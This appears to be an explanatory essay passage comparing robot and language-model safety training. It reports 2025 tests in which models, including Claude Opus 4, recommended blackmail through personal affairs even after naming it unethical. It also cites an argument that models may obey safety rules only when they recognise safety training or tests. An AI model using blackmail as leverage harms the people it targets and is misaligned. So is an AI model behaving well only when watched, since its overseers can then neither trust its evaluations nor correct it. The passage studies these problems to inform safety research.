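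A language model can also learn to avoid dangers from text. The model trained on advice chose better in the test dilemmas, even though it had never faced them before. No robot has learned to keep its balance through similar training. The closest case is the agent that learned to avoid falling off the edge of an arena without seeing a fall, and it needed people to mark the edge as dangerous. A language model may therefore need few or no examples of its own failures to learn about dangers that people have written about at length, such as blackmail.

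However, many of the models in the 2025 tests recognised the harm, and their reasoning often described blackmail as unethical or risky before recommending it. When Anthropic explicitly told Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage, the blackmail rate fell from 96% to 37%, which is still very high for forbidden behaviour. The delivery robot takes the icy ramp because it misjudges the danger, so a more accurate estimate would stop it, but that would not have stopped a model that had already recognised the harm and went ahead.

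The comparison with robots is weakest where a language model can tell a staged situation from a real one. A robot may also learn something peculiar to its practice area, for example that blue foam stairs are dangerous and grey concrete ones are not, but ice in a test hall is as slippery as ice on the street. A language model may behave differently simply because it recognises a test. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues that a model which can distinguish safety training from training on ordinary tasks can learn to respect safety rules only during safety training.

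More staged examples might give a model more practice both in handling dangerous situations and in recognising staged ones. A robot that makes a hundred more trips over a test ramp will usually estimate its risk on ramps better. But a hundred more artificial dilemmas may improve a model's responses to real dilemmas or only to artificial ones, and its scores on further artificial dilemmas would not show which.

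Realistic material makes a test harder to tell from real use. Williams and colleagues built tests for common misbehaviour from real conversations, but developers can't do the same for a catastrophe because they have no records of one to replay.
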